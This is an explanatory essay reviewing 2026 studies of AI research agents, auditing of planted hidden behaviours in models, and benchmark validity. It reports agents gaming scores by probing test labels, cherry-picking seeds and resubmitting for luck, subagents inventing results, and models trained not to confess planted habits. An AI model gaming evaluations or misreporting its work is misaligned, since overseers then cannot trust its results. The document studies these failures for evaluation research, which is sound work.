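performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time, another student that is right 75% of the time has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

The task was to judge which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 in five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000. But the agents could submit as often as they liked and see their test score each time, so the 0.97 is probably too high.

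Better evidence comes from trying the agents' methods elsewhere, and the results are mixed. Wen and colleagues tried two of the methods on mathematics and coding. The best one worked on both, while the other worked only on mathematics. They also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained 0.5 points, which is too little to distinguish from noise, and they suspect that they adapted it badly.

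The agents also found ways to raise the score that none of the researchers had predicted:

- In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often the correct one, so they could ignore the teacher.
- In coding, they ran the programs to see which ones worked. This is sensible in ordinary life, but the experiment is about work that the supervisor can't check.
- They trained the same model with many random seeds and kept the luckiest.
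- They changed one prediction at a time and watched whether the score rose or fell, which revealed the correct label.

Limiting the number of submissions stopped this only when the limit was extreme, at around ten in hundreds of hours.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a follow-up in August 2026, had stronger safeguards. The researchers asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten faults in small models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). The agents proposed training methods and saw scores on three to five benchmarks per fault, but never saw the test questions. A further benchmark was hidden from them entirely.

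The best methods closed 26% of the gap to a perfect score for sycophancy and 96% for reward hacking, with the other eight faults in between. For all ten faults, the leading method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and the gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. This is much better evidence that the agents' work carries over, although an untrained model is easy to beat and all these faults already had good tests.

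The agents' best methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven faults the researchers addressed. But each researcher had at most eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after seeing its score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts per fault. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

They confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. The true number may be higher, because the monitor was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 and could have missed some cases.

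### Are planted behaviours too easy to find?

The main objection to these tests is that a planted behaviour leaves traces that a natural one wouldn't. In *AuditBench*, when the agent had one model write the user's next message, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, as the users in its training examples had. This led the agent straight to the model's favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers. *Believe It or Not* (2025), a study of planted false beliefs, warns against describing a false fact as surprising in the documents that plant it, because an auditor could then find it by asking the model which of its beliefs are surprising.

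Such training also leaves traces inside the model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) showed that comparing a model's internal activity before and after training is often enough to reveal what the training was about.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested the objection in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They planted three harmless habits in two small models. One habit was mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turned to military matters. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that each version showed its habit about equally often. They then trained further models on the planted models' replies, which passes on the habit without the original, often unnatural, training text.

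One auditing tool, a language model that describes another model's internal activity, identified the habit 41.1% of the time in the models trained directly and 16.3% of the time in those trained on another model's replies. Habits were also often harder to find when Szablewski and colleagues added them to the model's original training data, which is closer to how a natural habit arises. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data didn't reliably hide the habits.

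I take this as good evidence that the usual ways of planting a behaviour make it too easy to find, at least for tools that look inside a model. It doesn't show how hard natural behaviours are to find, because all of these habits were planted too, and the models were tiny by current standards.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studied a behaviour that no researcher had planted for a test. Several Chinese models give false answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests but occasionally answer correctly, so they have evidently learned the facts. Some methods that work on models with planted behaviours also worked here. Having the model continue raw text was among the best, as in *AuditBench*. In the most striking case, training one model to be honest in general, with no examples about the censored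 subjects, raised the share of learned facts it revealed over ten answers from 26% to 73%.

But having the model write the user's message, the second-best tool in *AuditBench*, made the answers less honest than they were with no intervention. No method removed all the false answers. The task was also easier than an audit, because Casademunt and colleagues already knew which subjects to ask about. The censorship is natural only in a limited sense, since the developers trained it in deliberately.

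Planted behaviours can also be harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess, while a habit that a model picked up by accident may be easy to see. The success rate on planted behaviours could therefore overestimate or underestimate the rate on natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues respond by varying how they plant each behaviour. This seems right, because a tool that works on only one kind of planted model may be detecting the planting rather than the behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026) adds that a planted model should remain as capable as the original, which earlier studies seldom checked.

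The strongest reason to keep planting behaviours is that nobody has a complete list of a model's natural ones. Anthropic's auditing agents found quirks in Claude 4 that hadn't been planted, including a tendency to drift into what the company calls a "spiritual bliss" state, but this doesn't show how many others they missed.

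## Do benchmark scores predict performance on real research?

Every research benchmark substitutes a task that can be graded for real research, much as a planted behaviour stands in for a natural one that nobody knows how to grade. It helps to know what conclusions a score can support on its own before comparing the benchmark with real research. For example, on the 22 simulated worlds in DiscoverPhysics, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% in one attempt and 50% at least once in five attempts, and both figures describe the same runs.

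### One attempt or the best of several?

An agent might attempt three tasks five times each, passing the first every time, the second twice and the third never. Its average pass rate would be 47% (7 of 15 attempts). It would have passed 67% of the tasks at least once and 33% of them every time.

The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is called pass@k. If an agent made n attempts at a task and c of them succeeded, the usual estimate is

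pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For the second task, there are 10 ways to choose two of the five attempts, and in 3 of them both attempts failed. Pass@2 is therefore 70%.

Comparing the average with pass@5 shows how an agent's successes are spread across worlds. If Opus's chance of passing had been 26.4% in every world, it would have passed about 78% of worlds at least once in five attempts. It passed only 50%, so it must have been much better at some worlds than others. It failed all five attempts in half of the worlds and passed the rest about 53% of the time.

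Pass@k is a fair measure of usefulness only if someone can recognise the successful attempt. In a benchmark, each attempt can be checked against the known answer. A scientist who gets five different laws from five runs has to do more experiments to choose between them, so the average score across runs, or the share of tasks passed on every run, is a better guide to how useful the agent would be.

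### How uncertain is 11 out of 22?

The 50% means that Opus passed 11 of 22 worlds. For a proportion p measured on n tasks, the standard error is

SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.5 and n = 22, the standard error is 0.107. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors, or 21 percentage points, either way, so it runs from 29% to 71%. The calculation treats the 22 worlds as a random sample of similar worlds. It accounts for chance in which worlds the makers built, but not for any difference between those worlds and real research.

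GPT-5.5 passed 8 worlds, and the difference between it and Opus could easily be luck too. Even if Opus passed the same 8 and three more, the two models would differ on only three worlds. If they were equally good, all three would favor the same model a quarter of the time by chance.

Repeating the same tasks reduces a score's margin of error less than adding new ones. If Opus's 110 runs had been 110 separate tasks, the margin on its 26.4% average would be about 8 points. But five runs in one world tend to succeed or fail together, so the margin is 12 to 16 points, depending on how the successes were spread. Measuring a score near 50% to within 5 points takes about 384 tasks, far more than most of these benchmarks have.

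### What else moves a score?

The harness can affect a benchmark score more than the model does. On DiscoverPhysics, EvoSCM's harness raised GPT-5.5's pass rate by 49 points, more than the gap between the best and worst models in the original test.

Reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model works through a problem before it acts, also affects the results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 write research papers. With reasoning switched off, the agent skimmed the literature, wrote badly and finished within a few days. With extra-high reasoning, the literature review and the writing improved, but the main faults remained. At the maximum setting, the agent often timed out.

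A larger budget helps only if the agent uses it. Lee and colleagues set no time limit for the follow-up papers in Into the Unknown, but in early tests agents often stopped before their submissions were complete. So they relaunched each agent until it judged its work finished, up to five times. Without this step, the test would have measured how readily an agent gives up as well as how good its research is.

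A human baseline makes a benchmark score easier to interpret. In PaperBench, where agents try to reproduce machine-learning papers, the best agent at launch scored 21.0%. According to Abram, people with or working towards machine-learning PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours. They attempted only some of the papers, so the two averages aren't strictly comparable, but the human result shows that 100% is not a realistic standard for two days' work.

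### Does the test measure research ability?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A thousand-word spelling test gives a precise score, but it isn't a valid test of research ability. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. They advise benchmark makers to define the ability they want to measure, choose tasks that represent it, and keep unrelated skills from affecting the score. BixBench3 only partly meets the last recommendation, because Claude Opus 5 lost marks for putting files in the wrong format.

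The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues published in 2025, focuses on two conditions: an agent should be able to complete a task only if it has the ability being tested, and a pass should mean that it completed the task. On the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, an agent that did nothing scored 38%. Research benchmarks can fail both conditions. An agent can take its answer from an old output file without doing the analysis, or submit a table of measurements and pass a test that was meant to require a scientific law.

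Such faults are common. In October 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI announced the results of eight benchmark reviews in *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The reviewers verified one benchmark, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four. Even a benchmark without such faults may be a poor guide to how an agent would perform in a real laboratory, so some researchers have tested agents on real work.

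### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One question was how the personas that a language model adopts are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data unlike those it was built for. Each agent had six days, web access, $3,000 for calls to Claude Opus 4.8 and separate credit for graphics processors. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as conference reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

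The authors gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, a reject and a strong reject. The agents had nonetheless run hundreds of experiments and overcome every technical obstacle except a bug in the harness. Their first ideas were also reasonable and resembled the ones the authors had started with.

But the agents dropped those ideas after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the prediction model and, when none worked, concluded that no such signal could. Co-author Viet Nguyen called that conclusion "a huge leap".

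Each agent could send drafts to a reviewing agent that saw only the paper, and this reviewer never accepted one. It raised many of the faults that the human experts later found, but mixed them with minor complaints. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and they gave too much weight to an outside reviewing tool that had rated their early drafts favorably. Neither agent started over, although both had more than half of their $3,000 left at the end.

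Two papers are a small sample, and the graders weren't neutral, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. Still, the graders mainly criticized weak data and unsupported conclusions, and for one of the two questions, other readers can check those criticisms against the paper and logs the team released.

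To test whether the harness had held the agents back, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent did find real data for its tests, but it spent most of its $3,000 budget trying out ideas, ran out of money in just over two days, and made no new contribution either.

The time limit is a stronger objection. The original researchers had worked for months, and no human team tried the questions in six days, so the grades don't show how agents compare with people under the same conditions. But the two Opus agents left money unspent, which suggests that time wasn't their main problem. The instructions may have been part of the problem, because they required a paper and didn't give agents the option to stop and report that they had found nothing.

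Before seeing any results, twelve of the study's collaborators estimated the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept, and their median estimate was 30%. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, so even specialists underestimated the agents' engineering ability.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, whereas most of the papers in Into the Unknown failed the integrity check. The definitions explain some of the difference, since a paper can also fail the integrity check for a carelessly reported number. Supervision may explain some of it too. In the shadow evaluations, subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent, which was instructed to double-check their work, caught the problem each time.

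### Where research runs go wrong

Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, studied a much larger set of runs. They made 100 tasks, 70 of them open-ended, mostly from recent papers in seven fields. They told the agent what earlier work had established and what remained puzzling, but not the paper's method or result. Eight combinations of model and harness each attempted every task once, giving 800 runs that averaged 92 steps.

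Experts sorted the failures they found into 45 patterns, and an AI judge then labelled all 800 runs. On 50 runs that the experts had also labelled, the judge's agreement with them on individual patterns had a kappa of 0.75, compared with 0.53 for a language model given only the transcript. The judge did better partly because it had access to the code, logs and data, which can show, for example, that an agent never ran the method it described.

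Fei and colleagues conclude that the failures all arise because agents don't check their output against their evidence, revise it when it doesn't hold up, or question the approach they took. This explanation fits the shadow evaluations well. The researchers also attribute the failures to the models rather than the harnesses, because the same patterns appeared in all eight combinations of model and harness. That is less convincing, since six of the eight used Claude Code and no model ran in more than one harness. The researchers are also less confident in the labels for failures of reflection and adaptability, which their first conclusion depends on most.

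Choosing what to do next seems to be a particular weakness. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested five agents, each on the same 20 tasks, which were based on decisions that real biology laboratories had made. In each task, the agent gets the records that existed at the time and has to commit to the next step. Each task has 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided, and biologists checked the tasks. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, though Astra took a median of 5 minutes per task and Opus took 35. The table shows the results for all five agents together.

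| What the criterion asks the agent to do | Passed | Criteria no agent passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identify what something is | 47% | 32% |
| Reconstruct or explain | 38% | 37% |
| Qualify a claim | 33% | 39% |
| Integrate evidence | 31% | 38% |
| Quantify or read out a value | 30% | 46% |
| Choose, commit or rank | 21% | 64% |

No agent passed any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. In one task, four treatments kill cells, and one of them triggers an unusually strong early signal. Four of the five agents designed an experiment to test whether the signal causes cell death, but ranked it second.

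Reilly and colleagues then added a sentence to the task, telling the agent to put first whichever experiment could distinguish a cause from something that merely occurs alongside the effect. Astra's score rose from 4 to 15 out of 20. They tried similar hints on four other decisions that every agent had got wrong, running each once, and Astra got all four right.

The hints are good evidence that these tasks were possible and that Astra knew enough biology. They don't show that it could nearly do the job alone, because whoever wrote the hints already knew which consideration mattered in each task, and noticing it is much of a scientist's contribution. The low scores also partly reflect selection, since Reilly and colleagues reworked any task that a test agent passed too easily. Their company sells tasks like these, so it has an interest in showing that agents need them. The answer key is what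 a laboratory chose to do, which may not have been the best choice.

### Agents at work in two organisations

Epoch AI tested agents on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye report in *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026) that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. They still consider this a failure, because a person would have had to reject or revise every piece of work.

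GPT-6 Astra made one mistake that would have been especially easy to miss. In a pilot experiment, it capped the tested models' output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models. But Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and the staff now partly automate that step. As with Terminal-Bench-Science, removing solved tasks keeps the score down even as agents become more useful.

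In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for an employee. They included the top two models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, so even the best benchmark scores didn't guarantee acceptable work.

An overall index can also hide differences in what models are good at. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the earlier GPT-6 Astra was 2 points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the overall index but 3 points behind on software engineering. The software engineering score would have been a better guide for someone choosing a model to write analysis code.

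OpenAI has figures from its own researchers' daily work. In September, its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives estimated success rates from a second report in November. In October, agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. The 25% figure doesn't fit the idea that agents are good at engineering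 and weak only at judgement.

OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If agents succeed at 60% of routine jobs and 20% of hard ones, they succeed at 40% of an even mix. If researchers start giving them four routine jobs for every hard one, their success rate rises to 52% even though the agents haven't improved.

Giving everyone the same task avoids this problem. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a script that gives a model extra training. They were randomly assigned to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This measures how much a better model helps a person, which a test of agents working alone can't show. But the pilot used a single task with a number to improve, and Fable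 5 might help much less with deciding what to study.

### Beating a reference but not satisfying a scientist

On five of Singularity-Bench's six AI development tasks, at least one agent beat the human-built reference. Yet no paper in Lee and colleagues' Into the Unknown met all of its scientist's conditions. The results differ partly because a Singularity-Bench task counts as a win here if any one of 11 agents beats the reference, while Into the Unknown grades each paper separately and fails it if it misses a single condition.

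Working toward a score also differs from doing open-ended research. An agent with a score to beat can check after each attempt whether it is getting closer, and it can improve the score without understanding why a change worked. One of the tasks in Into the Unknown is to find where a theory of plasmas stops predicting the results of a detailed simulation, and which of the theory's assumptions fails first. The agent has no score to measure its progress on this task, and it has to decide which simulations would answer the question before running them.

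Even with a score to improve, agents can fall well short of human researchers. Epoch AI's InnovationEval asked agents to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In the paper's technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the agents' best efforts achieved 15% of that technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. InnovationEval has tried only this one technique so far, but the result suggests that agents find it much harder to match a new idea than to beat an ordinary baseline.

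### What do AI's mathematical proofs show?

AI systems have become very good at mathematics. According to Abram, AlphaProof, which works with a computer proof checker, reached the silver-medal standard on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Later systems reached the gold-medal standard on the 2025 problems. The Olympiad uses new problems each year, so recall alone is unlikely to explain these results. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra has since set a record on the mathematics part of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

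Mathematics also suits agents unusually well. As Abram explains, a program can verify every step of a formal proof, so an agent can be useful even if it fails almost every time. If each independent attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, there is a 99% chance that at least one of 5,000 attempts will succeed. The checker will find that proof, so pass@k measures a capability people can use here.

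Most empirical research has no equivalent of a proof checker. A checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but it can't determine whether seeds sprouted sooner because someone soaked them or because they stood next to a heater. An agent that produced 5,000 explanations would still need experiments to choose between them, and in biology each experiment can take weeks. Abram adds that a system that excels at formal proofs may still struggle to choose the right physical model or interpret a numerical result.

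A reliable automatic judge of research would make empirical work more like mathematics. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that developers could use one to train agents and make rapid progress. The reviewing agent in their study never accepted a paper that the experts later rejected, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. Testing the agent on good papers it hasn't seen before would help show whether it can do better than that.
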